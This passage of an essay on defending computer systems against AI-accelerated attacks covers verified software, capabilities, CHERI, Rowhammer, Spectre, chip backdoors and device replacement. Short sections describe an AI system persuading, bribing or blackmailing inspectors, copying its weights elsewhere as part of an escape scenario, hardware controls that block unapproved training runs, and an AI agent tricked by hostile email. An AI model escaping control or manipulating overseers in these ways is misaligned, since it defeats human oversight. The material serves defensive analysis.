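Ten AI agents working by themselves wrote lean-zip, a program in Lean that does the same job as zlib, a compression library found in a vast number of products. They also proved it correct. Their main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original.

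*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the verified program. The tester removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had a Claude agent attack it. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of altered files and check for crashes. In 105,823,818 runs over about 19 hours, the fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found two flaws outside it.

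One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, and no theorems covered that part. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without comparing the recorded size with the size of the file itself. A 156-byte file could therefore list an enormous size and crash the program.

The other flaw was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime allocates 24 + *n*, with the extra 24 for its own records. A 64-bit computer does this sum modulo 2^64, so if *n* is 2^64 − 1, the result is 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but allows the program to read far more data into them. The flaw affected every version of Lean 4 until then, and another 156-byte ZIP file could trigger it. The agents' proofs had assumed that the runtime was correct.

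The clean result for the verified code is encouraging, but the proofs may not be the only reason for it. Lean is a memory-safe language, so even unverified Lean programs should contain few memory errors. Fuzzing found none in the unverified archive code itself, although that code triggered the one in the runtime. Fuzzers also mainly detect crashes and illegal uses of memory, so they could have missed a run that produced the wrong data without crashing. The proofs are the better protection against that kind of error.

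The main theorem also has a gap similar to the one in the sorting example, because a pair of functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The theorem covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, but an attacker would send a file that no correctly working compressor had produced. The agents proved other properties of the program, including facts about the compression format, but someone who read only the main theorem would overestimate what it guarantees.

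### Flaws in other verified systems

In 2011, Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in CompCert when they tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. According to the lean-zip article, they found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation steps, but found some in the unverified part that reads the source code.

The tools that connect a program to its proof can also be wrong. Klaus and colleagues used two tools that translate Rust into Lean, and a separate analysis had found that one of them, Hax, does not always preserve the meaning of the original code. If the translation is wrong, the proof may be valid for the Lean version but not for the Rust program. Klaus and colleagues avoided this problem by using Hax only for simple functions that it translates reliably.

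These cases suggest that once the core of a system has been proved correct, attackers will turn to the unverified code around it, the runtime below it, the translation tools and the gaps in the specification. They will have fewer places to search, which is a gain for security, but a single flaw in any of them can be enough for an attack. The flaw in Lean's runtime was in one short function.

Jay Gazlay of CISA suggested that the gain from verification might be large. In the October 2026 talk in which he advised agencies to ignore most flaws, he said that software that is "not formally verified is found to have a tremendous number of vulnerabilities", according to MeriTalk. His team sees a great many vulnerability reports, so the remark carries some weight. But he gave no counts, and verified programs also tend to be small and to have been checked line by line by experts, which could itself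 reduce vulnerabilities. A fair comparison would use unverified programs of the same size and purpose that had received as much attention.

### The dispute over provable safety

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that powerful AI should run only with proofs of safety, but they admitted that no AI could yet verify code on the scale they needed. The results of 2026 provide part of that ability, at least where people supply the theorem. Critics who accept this can still doubt that anyone can write down the properties that matter.

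Whether they are right depends on the property. "Program A cannot read program B's memory" refers only to things inside a computer, and seL4 shows that people can state and prove it. "This AI system will never help anyone build a weapon" refers to people, their intentions and the physical world. In Tegmark and Omohundro's terms, *φ* would have to define "help" exactly, and the axioms *T* would have to describe the world as well as the device. If *T* left out one way of making a weapon, the proof could be valid and the system still dangerous. Nobody knows how to write such a *T*, and better provers will not solve that problem.

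A defender of the programme could replace the vague property with a stricter, simpler one. For instance, a machine that makes DNA could accept only orders digitally signed by two approved inspectors. Someone could prove this because it is a property of the machine. But safety would then depend on the inspectors, and Tegmark and Omohundro themselves expect a powerful AI to persuade, bribe or blackmail people.

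The critics' case is even stronger for neural networks. Developers use them largely for tasks that nobody can specify, such as recognising a face or answering a question sensibly. Tegmark and Omohundro hope to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. Nobody has done this for a large language model, and it is hard to see what the specification would be.

Premise 5 requires much less. Proving that the home router's settings page never writes outside its memory, and that only someone who has logged in can change a setting, would help a great deal to keep intruders out. This doesn't require defining harm, or even describing everything the page should do. Proving partial specifications like these leaves other mistakes possible, but it rules out many of the ones that let an attacker take over.

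Larger products will be harder to prove correct. A hospital's record system needs rules about who may read a file, with exceptions for emergencies, transfers and staff who cover for one another. The hospital has to agree on these rules before anyone can prove that the software follows them, and AI cannot make that decision for the hospital.

Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation, the messaging service Signal and the non-profit that develops Lean are trying to verify Signal's protocol and its implementation in Rust. Cryptographers know how to define Signal's central promise, that only the sender and the recipient can read a message. The project will therefore test whether proof can keep up with a large, changing product that people already use. It will show much less about whether anyone can specify safe behaviour for an AI system.

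## Isolation, least authority and trustworthy hardware

Most devices will always contain some software that nobody has proved correct, so it matters how far an intruder can get after taking over one flawed part. Least authority, the rule that each program gets only the access its current task needs, is meant to limit what the intruder can reach from there.

### A sorting routine under two sets of rules

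Suppose a pharmacist opens a stranger's spreadsheet of drug orders. The spreadsheet program passes the orders to a sorting routine, and a flaw in that routine lets a specially crafted entry run the stranger's instructions.

Windows, macOS and Linux mostly protect files with access lists, which record who may read or change each file. If a pharmacist starts a program that contains a stranger's code, the operating system gives that code her access. It can open the patient records because she is on their access list. It can also read her mail, encrypt her documents and send copies over the network without any check malfunctioning.

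An object capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. In a system built on capabilities, the spreadsheet program gives the stranger's sorting routine a reference to the list of drug orders and nothing else. The routine cannot open the patient file or any other file, even if it has the file's name. Because it must be able to rewrite the list, it can still change the quantities in the drug orders, which could harm a patient.

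*The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) uses two Unix commands that copy files to show how close ordinary systems already come to least authority. *cp* receives two file names and opens the files itself, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. *cat* can receive two files that are already open, and then needs access to nothing else. Unix nevertheless runs both with all the user's rights.

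The usual compromise is a sandbox, which gives a program a fixed set of permissions when it starts. Miller and his co-authors object that nobody knows in advance which files the program will need, and that asking the user each time produces too many dialog boxes. They propose treating the user's choice of a file as permission to use it, so that when the user picks a file in the "Open" window, the program receives only that file. They tried this in CapDesk, a prototype desktop, and in Polaris, which applied least authority to existing programs.

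A program can pass a capability only to programs it can already contact, so a group of programs with no outside contacts cannot leak anything. An owner who may want to withdraw access can hand out a reference to a go-between that forwards requests, and later switch the go-between off. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) makes these points in response to critics who objected that a program can pass its capabilities to anyone and that nobody can take them back. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities are fundamentally different from access lists, not just another way of storing them.

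A rough count shows how much least authority could help. If a user has 20 programs and 500 folders, and every program can damage every folder, there are 10,000 ways for a flawed program to damage a folder. If each program can damage only the five folders it needs, there are 100. If one of the 20 is a backup program that needs all 500 folders, the total is 595. That is still 94% fewer than 10,000, though attackers will concentrate on the backup program.

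### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* illustrates another weakness of access lists with a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had its own permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics. That directory also held the company's billing records. A user asked the compiler to save some debugging output and gave it the name of the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the request and the billing information was lost.

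Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for two parties, with authority from each, and could not indicate whose authority it was using. To fix this by checking file names, the compiler would have needed a list of every sensitive file, including those Tymshare had not yet created. Tymshare instead let programs declare which of two authorities they were using, but some programs needed more than two.

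Capabilities prevent this problem by having the user give the compiler a reference to the output file instead of a name. A user with no reference to the billing file cannot supply one. A program can still misuse its authority if it holds references to two files and an attacker's input determines which one it writes to. An AI agent that reads a stranger's email while holding its owner's passwords is vulnerable in much the same way as Tymshare's compiler.

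### Old software inside a small verified system

Owners can keep using their old software if a new system confines it. One project that Peterson and colleagues list runs Linux on top of the verified seL4 kernel, which treats all of Linux as a single untrusted program.

The maker of a medical pump, for example, has years of Linux software for the touch screen and the network, and that software probably contains many flaws. Engineers put all of it in one compartment and a small program that drives the motor in another. They give Linux capabilities for the screen, the network card and one message channel to the motor program. If they assigned the capabilities correctly and the hardware works correctly, seL4's proof implies that an intruder who takes over all of Linux still cannot access the motor program's memory. The engineers must also limit which memory the network card can access, because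 such cards can write to memory without going through the processor.

DARPA tried this approach on real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, or HACMS. One was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. At the start of the programme, DARPA's team of professional attackers could take over the helicopter fairly easily. Engineers then divided its software into partitions on a verified base. In 2015 the attackers had six weeks to try again. DARPA gave them access to a partition that ran non-essential equipment such as the camera, a head start that real attackers would rarely get. They could not break out of that partition or interfere with the flight.

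The HACMS helicopter test showed that attackers who began inside one part of the system could not take over the aircraft from there. This is a narrower result than Dalrymple (2025) claims in *flexHEG*, which takes HACMS as proof that people can build software "completely free of exploitable bugs". The attackers' failure is also weak evidence about better attackers, so confidence against those has to come from the proof. Still, the result is good evidence for premise 5, because the engineers secured an existing aircraft without proving all of its software correct.

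The same approach would be harder to apply to the servers that run AI models. Dalrymple notes that this would require adding drivers for Nvidia's accelerators to seL4 and verifying them, which he expects to take a lot of work.

### Every opening can be misused

The pump's motor program has to accept messages from Linux so that a nurse can change the dose on the touch screen. An intruder who controls Linux can send the same messages. If the motor program accepts any rate up to 999 millilitres an hour, the isolation does little to protect the patient. If it refuses anything above 50, the patient is safer from the intruder, but the nurse can't set a rate of 200 in an emergency. The hospital could require the nurse to press a physical button for high rates, but someone has to think of that rule and get it right.

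Finer isolation creates more of these decisions. Ten compartments have 45 possible connections between them, and 100 compartments have 4,950. Most pairs never need to communicate, but designers have to work out which do and what each may ask for. Crossing a boundary also takes time. Kressel, Lefeuvre and Olivier (2023), in *Software Compartmentalization Trade-Offs with Hardware Capabilities*, divided two popular programs into compartments in two ways, each with a different trade-off between engineering effort, security and speed.

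Even so, an intruder who has to attack through a narrow channel has much less code to search for flaws than one who can attack any part of Linux. This limit matters more as AI makes flaws easier to find.

### CHERI's checked pointers

An operating system can separate a spreadsheet program from a mail program, but the spreadsheet's sorting routine usually shares memory with the rest of the spreadsheet program. CHERI, a processor technology developed by the University of Cambridge and SRI International, puts boundaries between parts of the same program.

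In an ordinary processor, a pointer is a 64-bit number giving an address in memory. A CHERI pointer has 128 bits, which hold the address, the range of memory the program may access through it, and what the program may do there. The hardware also keeps a separate validity bit for each pointer. A program can narrow a pointer's limits but never widen them. If it writes ordinary data over a pointer, the hardware clears the validity bit and the pointer stops working.

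On the home router, the pointer to the user-name slot would cover only 64 bytes. If a visitor sent 200 bytes, the processor would stop the program at the 65th, even though the programmer forgot to check the length. The router might restart, but the visitor would not control it. To prevent the use of released memory, the system must also find old pointers to that memory and invalidate them.

Microsoft's security staff reviewed the memory errors reported to the company in 2019 and estimated that CHERI, combined with other protections, would have stopped at least two thirds of them. If memory errors made up about 70% of Microsoft's vulnerabilities, as the company has reported, the combination would have stopped a little under half of all its vulnerabilities that year.

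CHERI slows some programs much more than others. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues, 2026) measured the slowdown on Morello, a prototype server processor from Arm. Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, ran 5% slower. The database LevelDB had an average overhead of 53% when its data fitted in memory. CHERI pointers take up twice the space, so programs that constantly follow pointers make worse use of the processor's fast cache memory. In the worst case, a queue shared between two parts of a program took more than nine times as long.

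These figures are far above the 3% that Peterson and colleagues thought companies would tolerate, but part of the slowdown comes from the Morello prototype. *CHERI Performance Enhancement for a Bytecode Interpreter* (2023) found that Python programs on Morello took 1.4 to 2 times as long, although the processor carried out only 7 to 32% more instructions. According to the paper, much of the slowdown comes from the compiler, and newer processors should do better.

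Adapting a program to CHERI usually takes little new code. Meignan--Masson and colleagues added 140 lines to Redis, which has 281,000, and 35 to SQLite, which has 404,000. Most of the changes to Redis corrected places where it stored a pointer as an ordinary number. But one missing library can prevent a large program from being adapted. The team could not port MySQL, which has about four million lines, because it found no version of OpenSSL that worked in CHERI's strict mode. OpenSSL had the Heartbleed flaw, so it would be an obvious candidate for this protection.

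No maker appears to sell a phone, laptop or server with CHERI. Small chips for embedded devices are closer to market because Microsoft Research designed a version of CHERI for them, called CHERIoT (*CHERI under Fault Injection*, 2026). The British company SCI Semiconductor showed the first samples of its ICENI chips in March 2026 (Embedded Computing Design, 2026). By September it had orders worth over £2 million and was raising money to increase production (Tech.eu, *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips*, 2026). At £2 a chip, those orders would cover a million chips, while the industry ships tens of billions of microcontrollers a year. In November, *SCI Semiconductor* (Hackett, 2026) still described the company as developing ICENI.

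A chip maker can also license a CHERI processor design from Codasip, which plans to sell complete chips as well (Cox, 2026, *Codasip Shifts Focus to Cyber-Resilient SoCs, Divests Low-End RISC-V Business*). OpenTitan, an open-source security chip that already ships in Chromebooks, may be the most promising way to get CHERI into common products. The project plans to make CHERI optional in the chip's next version, so customers with certified software will not have to change that software (OpenTitan, 2026).

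### Rowhammer

Everything so far assumes that memory holds what the processor wrote there. Rowhammer attacks break that assumption without exploiting any software flaw.

Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in rows packed closely together. Reading a row slightly disturbs the charge in its neighbours. The memory regularly restores every charge, about every 32 milliseconds in current DDR5 memory. A program that reads the same row repeatedly can flip bits in the next row before their charge is restored. If each reading takes 50 nanoseconds, the program can make 640,000 readings in 32 milliseconds. In 2014, it took about 139,000 readings to flip a bit in the weakest chips that researchers tested. By 2020 it took fewer than 5,000, because makers had packed the rows more tightly.

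An attacker can use a single flipped bit to take over a machine. The operating system keeps tables in memory that record which parts of memory each program may use. If the attacker flips the right bit in one of these tables, the attacker's program can gain write access to the table and then give itself access to all of memory. Proofs and safe languages do not prevent this, because the software is running correctly on corrupted data.

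Memory makers responded by adding circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. In September 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich and Google published Phoenix, an attack that defeats this protection in DDR5 memory from SK Hynix. The circuits do not monitor certain moments in the refresh cycle, and the attack times its readings to those moments. Phoenix worked on all 15 modules the researchers tested and took full control of an ordinary computer in as little as 109 seconds. Refreshing the memory three times as often stopped the attack but slowed the machine by about 8%. Owners cannot patch the protective circuits in modules they already have.

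AI accelerators are vulnerable too. In 2025 a team at the University of Toronto flipped one bit in the memory of an Nvidia A6000 and cut the accuracy of an image-recognition model from about 80% to under 1%. Error-correcting memory stopped that attack but reduced speed by up to 10%.

An attacker generally has to be running a program on the target machine before they can use Rowhammer. Rowhammer is therefore less useful for breaking into a router than for escaping from a compartment, and isolation is meant to prevent such escapes.

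### Speculative side channels

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, which exploit the way fast processors predict what a program will do next. Suppose a program on a shared server checks that a requested position is below 64 before reading that position in a list. The limit of 64 takes about 100 nanoseconds to arrive from slow memory. Instead of waiting, the processor predicts that the check will pass, because it has passed a thousand times before, and goes ahead with the read.

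An attacker now asks for position 5,000, where another user's password is stored. The processor reads the letter "k", which computers store as the number 107. The program then uses that number to look up entry 107 in a table, and the processor copies the entry into its cache. Then the limit arrives, the check fails, and the processor discards its work, but entry 107 stays in the cache. The attacker measures how long each of the 256 table entries takes to load. Entry 107 loads much faster than the rest, so the attacker knows the letter was "k". The attacker repeats this for the next letter.

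The program's bounds check was correct, and someone could even have proved it correct. But such a proof normally covers only what the processor's instructions compute, not how long they take or what they leave in the cache.

A processor that never guessed would be safe from this attack but far slower. Another remedy is to write programs so that neither their timing nor the memory addresses they use depend on any secret. *BLACKOUT* (2025) uses CHERI hardware to enforce this rule as well as memory safety, and reports an average slowdown of 23.5% on small test programs. That slowdown might be acceptable for code that handles passwords and keys, but probably not for everything a server does.

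### Backdoors in the chip itself

Rowhammer and Spectre exploit accidental flaws, but someone could also plant a flaw on purpose. A chip company includes ready-made blocks from other firms in its design, lays out the circuits with other companies' software, and usually sends the design to a separate factory. At any of these stages, someone could add a circuit that gives full control of the chip to any program that presents a secret 128-bit number.

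Testing would not find a hidden circuit triggered by a single 128-bit number, because trying every such number at a billion guesses a second would take about 10^22 years. Inspecting the chip is also hard, because the circuit can be tiny and the chip has billions of parts. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan built a backdoor whose key part was a small capacitor. Each time a program carried out a certain rare operation, the capacitor gained a little charge, and once it was full, the program gained full privileges. There seems to be no confirmed public case of a factory secretly adding such a circuit to a widely sold processor, but this is only mildly reassuring because a good backdoor would be very hard to confirm.

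Buyers have several partial defences.

| Defence | What it helps against | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open designs | Backdoors in the published design | Changes by layout software or the factory | Makers give up trade secrets |
| Chips from two suppliers, with results compared | One chip falsifying results | Secrets leaked by either chip | Twice the hardware, and a trusted way to compare |
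| Randomised layout on reprogrammable chips | A factory that needs to know where a circuit will be | Backdoors in the software that loads the circuit | Much larger and slower chips |
| Physical sampling | Changes to every chip in a batch | Changes to a few chips, or very small ones | Destroyed samples, microscopes and a trusted layout to compare with |

Using two suppliers can make it more likely that a secret leaks. Suppose each supplier's chip has a 5% chance of containing a backdoor, independently of the other. A false result goes unnoticed only if both chips falsify it, and the chance of that is at most 0.25%. But if both chips handle the same secret key, the chance that at least one could leak it rises from 5% to nearly 10%.

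Randomised layout relies on field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the owner configures after buying them. The factory cannot easily tamper with the password check if it doesn't know where on the chip the owner will put it. But Kuon and Rose estimated in 2007 that logic on such a chip takes up about 35 times the area of the same logic on a custom chip and runs three to four times slower. A bank might accept that for a device that guards its keys, but an AI company could not accept it for its accelerators.

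In physical sampling, an inspector grinds a chip down layer by layer and photographs it with an electron microscope. In 2023, German researchers used this method to find 37 of 40 deliberate changes across four chips. The three they missed were all in the chip with the smallest features, and the best processors have much smaller features than that chip. The inspector's sample also has to include an altered chip. If an attacker alters 1% of a large batch, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including one. If the attacker alters only 0.1%, because those chips are going to a particular customer, the chance is 26%.

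### Where chip makers already use proof

Chip makers adopted formal verification earlier than most software companies because they cannot patch a circuit after selling it. In 1994 a fault in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium cost the company $475 million. The fault gave a wrong answer in about one of every nine billion random divisions, so a test of a million random divisions would have had about a 0.01% chance of finding it. Intel and its competitors now routinely prove that their arithmetic circuits are correct. Chip makers also routinely use tools to prove that the final network of logic gates does the same thing as the engineers' written description.

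*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking the security properties of a whole chip still depends on labour-intensive methods, and that engineers often have to identify by hand which parts need protecting. Mistakes can remain in chips for years. Sinkclose, a flaw disclosed in 2024 that lets an intruder hide below the operating system, had been in AMD processors since 2006.

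Hasan and colleagues also used AI to examine a module in an open accelerator design from Nvidia. The module receives commands and passes them to other parts of the chip. The AI system found that the module never checked who had sent a command, and wrote 31 test requests. The module accepted all of them and forwarded 30 to working parts of the chip, including parts that control access to memory. This may be harmless if the surrounding chip blocks untrusted commands first, and Hasan and colleagues do not claim that finished products are vulnerable. But it shows that a chip can have a security gap even if each of its parts matches its description.

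Even a complete proof of a chip's logic would not rule out Rowhammer attacks, because the proof treats each bit as either 0 or 1. Ruling them out would require a mathematical model of how charge leaks between rows of memory. A proof about the design also cannot show that the factory built the chip to that design.

### Tamper-resistant hardware around AI accelerators

Dalrymple proposes a set of requirements, which he calls flexHEG, for AI accelerators that are protected against people with physical access to them, including their owners. Owners should be able to trust that the hardware will never spy on their work or falsify it. A governing authority should be able to block certain computations, such as a very large training run that has not passed a safety evaluation, and the owner should be unable to override the block. The rules should be public, and the authority should be able to change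 them about every ten minutes.

The design has six components. A casing with sensors detects attempts to cut, heat or probe the chip. Noise generators hide the faint electromagnetic and ultrasonic signals that could reveal what the chip is computing. If the sensors detect tampering, a self-disabling mechanism destroys the keys needed to read the memory. A separate secure processor checks each computation against the current rules. The chip also needs a way to receive signed rule updates, and encrypted links to the other chips in its cluster.

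Dalrymple acknowledges that some of these problems lack complete solutions, and he is less sure about resisting physical attacks than about removing software flaws. He argues that any signal must cross the surface of the chip's casing, so engineers should be able to list and block every route out. That sounds reasonable, but Rowhammer and Spectre became serious problems because designers had missed a physical effect.

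Sensors that can destroy a chip also have to be extremely reliable. If each chip gave one false alarm in 100 years, a data centre with 100,000 accelerators would lose about 1,000 a year. At $30,000 each, that would cost $30 million a year.

The main benefit for premise 5 would be protecting model weights. If only the secure processor could decrypt the weights, an intruder who controlled the server's operating system could not simply copy them. This would make it considerably harder for an AI system to place copies of itself elsewhere, which is the second step of Ord's scenario, but it would not protect routers or hospital pumps.

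The proposal also creates a new target. Anyone able to sign rule updates could stop every compliant accelerator in the world within minutes, and an attacker could gain that ability by stealing the keys or deceiving the people who hold them. Dalrymple would require several parties to approve each update, and would let them permanently give up certain powers so that nobody could use them later. If five of nine parties had to approve, an attacker would need to compromise five, which is much harder than compromising one. But if all nine kept their keys on the same kind of flawed device, a single exploit might be enough.

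## Replacing the world's devices

Safe languages, proofs and isolation can make a new device much harder to take over, but they don't protect a device that nobody updates or replaces. Part of Premise 5 is that the world can have secure devices. Whether that is true depends on who would pay for them and how long the changeover would take.

### Why known techniques went unused

Peterson and colleagues hold that engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, and that these would be enough if society could rebuild its computers from scratch. The reasons it has not done so are mostly economic.

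Buyers cannot tell how secure a device is. Suppose a shop sells one home router for $50 and another for $56, and the extra $6 pays for a settings page written in a memory-safe language. Both are advertised as secure and equally fast. Buyers will sensibly choose the cheaper router, and the maker of the better one will lose sales until it drops the extra work. Used cars have the same problem, since buyers who cannot recognise a bad car won't pay more for a good one.

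Even buyers who could see the difference might not pay for it, because other people bear much of the loss. Criminals sold access to 369,000 hijacked devices through SocksEscort, and their customers used those connections against strangers. Most of the devices' owners could probably still use the internet as usual. If preventing a flaw costs $2 per router and spares strangers $20 of harm per router, society gains from preventing it but the maker and the owner do not. Software licences also usually exclude the maker's liability.

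A company may also gain too little from rewriting shared code to pay for the work alone. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same library, a rewrite would cost $500,000, and each company would save $5,000 from it. Together they would save ten times the cost, but any company that paid for the rewrite alone would lose $495,000. IFP argues that market forces cannot solve this coordination problem. It notes that only a handful of volunteers maintained the Log4j library when its 2021 flaw was discovered.

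Old software also keeps its users on old designs. If a hospital bought computers with a capability-based operating system, its scanner software would not run on them. The scanner's maker would have too few customers to justify writing a new version, so other hospitals would not buy the computers either. Gekker and colleagues add that distribution, integration, cost and a lack of organisational capacity can delay adoption even where a fix exists.

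Labels could help buyers who want security, liability could make sellers care about losses to people who aren't their customers, and public money could pay for shared code. But these measures wouldn't make the hospital's old software run on a new design.

### How long replacement takes

Suppose every device lasts exactly 12 years, the devices in use today range evenly in age from 0 to 12 years, and every device sold from today is secure. After *t* years, the share of devices in use that were sold before today is 1 − *t*/12. After five years, it is 7/12, or 58%.

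The 12-year life is only an illustration, and the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Old devices after five years |
|---|---|
| Every device lasts 12 years | 58% |
| The same, but the number of devices grows by 5% a year | 51% |
| Owners discard one device in 12 each year, whatever its age | 65% |
| Every device lasts 12 years, but secure ones go on sale a year from now | 67% |
| Every device lasts 4 years, as many phones do | 0% |
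| Every device lasts 25 years, as some industrial controllers do | 80% |

If owners discard devices regardless of age, 35% of the old ones are still in use after 12 years. This assumption is probably more realistic than a fixed lifespan, since some people replace a router after three years and others keep one until it breaks.

AI is improving much faster than this. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the cyber tasks models can complete would double about 13 times in five years. Five years is too far to extrapolate reliably, but the next year alone is a problem. Even if every device sold from December 2026 were secure, 92% of the devices in use a year later would have been sold before then, and the NCSC's Peter Haigh expects open-weight models to have roughly matched GPT-6 Astra by the end of that year. Replacement therefore cannot be the main defence against those models,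 though it could matter a great deal against later ones.

Replacing every device in three years would require makers to produce at four times the normal rate, and they would have few customers for the following nine years. New software can spread much faster than new hardware. If 60% of old devices could receive hardened software as an update, 23% of devices would remain unhardened after five years, instead of 58%. A working update mechanism that the maker still uses is therefore one of the most valuable security features a device can have.

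### Growing the new system inside the old one

Peterson and colleagues call their preferred strategy a "genetic takeover". The term comes from a theory about the origin of life, in which one kind of genetic material develops inside organisms based on another and eventually replaces it. The new computer system has to work alongside the old one and be competitive while the old one still dominates. Once enough people use the new system, they can abandon the old one. Personal computers displaced mainframes this way, starting with jobs that mainframes did not do.

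They compare this to earthquake safety. A city with thousands of unsafe buildings gradually becomes safer without demolishing them all, because its building code requires owners to reinforce a building when they renovate it for other reasons.

The comparison with reinforcing buildings against earthquakes is a good answer to anyone who thinks the cost of starting again makes the problem hopeless. But attackers, unlike earthquakes, look for the weakest target. Reinforcing 90% of a city's buildings protects roughly 90% of the occupants, but securing 90% of a company's computers still leaves an intruder a way in, although it makes going further harder. Owners also renovate buildings but mostly throw routers away.

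In 2017 the paper listed six promising projects, including CHERI and the use of seL4 to host Linux, and acknowledged that none had been widely adopted. The clearest success since then, Android's move to Rust, was not on the list. Rust code can call C code and run beside it on the same phone, and Google's engineers found that they worked faster in Rust. CHERI can also run old programs after small changes, but it is not yet competitive because of the slowdowns on Arm's prototype and the lack of chips on sale. The strategy therefore seems sound, but only for techniques that people would want to use even if they cared little about security.

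### What to secure first

Replacement could start with the most widely shared components. After Forescout's study of network stacks, Siemens identified affected controllers in three of its building-automation product lines, according to Help Net Security. One repaired stack could serve all three and would reduce the danger that a single flaw exposes thousands of buildings at once. Several projects have already issued fixes for flaws that Forescout reported to them.

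Public money makes the most sense here, because no company has enough reason to pay by itself. The Great Refactor would spend it on translating libraries into Rust. IFP also wants the US government to favour memory-safe products when it buys software, which would give suppliers a reason to adopt the new libraries. However, the new libraries would help only old devices that still receive updates.

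Another approach is to start with critical infrastructure. Peterson and colleagues call capability-based upgrades to the electricity grid's software by far the most urgent of their recommendations. Suppose power, water, hospitals and large data centres use 2% of the world's devices. Owners replace about 8% of all devices in a normal year, so replacing that 2% would take a quarter of a year's production if factories could switch freely between products. In practice it would be harder, because a phone factory can't simply switch to making turbine controllers, and somebody has to certify the new equipment and install it without stopping the plant. But the catastrophic damage would mostly happen in these places, so even slow progress there matters more than replacing home routers quickly.

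Equipment that nobody can repair or soon replace can only be shielded. Lee starts with an inventory, because owners cannot protect devices they have forgotten. He then uses the network to limit which machines can reach the equipment, since industrial equipment usually communicates with very few others. If a controller needs to exchange messages with only two of the 5,000 computers on a company's network, the network can block messages to it from the other 4,998. An intruder who has taken over one of those must then take over one of the two to reach the controller. This protection works even if nobody knows what flaws the controller has.

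Lee also recommends a firewall that inspects each message and blocks exploits, a practice known as virtual patching. This is less reliable against AI because a firewall mainly detects attacks that somebody has already described. A firewall is also a device with its own flaws, and intruders in the PHP2Shell attacks targeted firewalls from two well-known makers.

### A device with no vendor left

The wireless access point in Forescout's study, whose maker has closed and whose administrator login is fixed, is a useful test of these strategies.

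A translated network stack would not help this access point, because no company remains to build the new code into its software. Takeover from within would improve only the next model someone buys. A programme for critical infrastructure would help only if it led the owner to replace the access point.

Shielding the access point would help somewhat. The owner could block access to its settings page from the internet and the rest of the office, so that a stranger abroad could not use the fixed login. But an access point has to accept radio messages from anyone nearby and carries other people's traffic, so the owner cannot restrict it to two trusted machines. Replacing it is the sensible choice and should cost a few hundred dollars at most. Shielding suits a hospital scanner with the same network stack much better, because the scanner might cost a million dollars and communicates with only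 a few machines.

Barry Mainz, Forescout's chief executive, argues that containing risk must take priority over patching for equipment like this, according to Help Net Security. His company sells products for containing risk, but he is right about devices that nobody will ever patch.

Governments could also require a company that shuts down to publish its source code and the means of installing new software. Volunteers already maintain replacement software for many home routers, and they would probably do the same for other popular devices, though not for obscure ones. Publishing the source code would also make attacks easier, because flaws are easier to find in source code than in a compiled program.

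### What the rules require

Laws and official guidance apply mainly to new products.

| Rule | What it asks of makers | Does it reach devices already sold? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties, since 11 September 2026 | Report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents | Yes |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main duties, from 11 December 2027 | Secure design and settings, and free security updates during a stated support period | Only after a "substantial modification" |
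| UK consumer device rules, since 29 April 2024 | No shared or easily guessed default passwords, a contact for reporting flaws, and a published end date for updates | No |
| US Cyber Trust Mark, under rules adopted in 2024 | Meet a security standard in order to display a voluntary label | No |
| US memory-safety guidance | Publish a plan for dealing with memory errors in existing products, by 1 January 2026 | Yes, but it is voluntary |
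| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensate people whom a defective product harms, even without negligence | No, only products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is the most demanding of these. It covers most products with software that connect to other devices or a network, although medical devices and cars have separate rules. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, makers do not have to report a zero-day that nobody is known to have exploited. The reporting rules also cover products sold before December 2027, but the Act does not require makers to fix those products.

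From December 2027, makers may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and they must turn on automatic security updates by default where appropriate. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that these duties apply to a product sold earlier only if somebody substantially modifies it, by changing its purpose or making a change that affects its compliance. This is very close to the building code in the 2017 paper, with substantial modification in place of renovation. The rule also gives makers a reason to avoid substantial improvements to old products, though ordinary security patches do not count as substantial modifications.

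The law requires makers to support a product for as long as people are likely to use it, and for at least five years unless they will use it for less. If makers of 12-year devices offered only five years of support, 7/12 of those devices (again 58%) would be past the end of support at any time. The law should prevent this by requiring about 12 years of support for a device expected to last that long. But makers will estimate how long their devices will be used, and regulators will have to challenge estimates that are too short.

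A company that closes must warn regulators and, as far as possible, its customers, but nobody has to keep patching its devices. The owner of Forescout's access point would have received only a warning.

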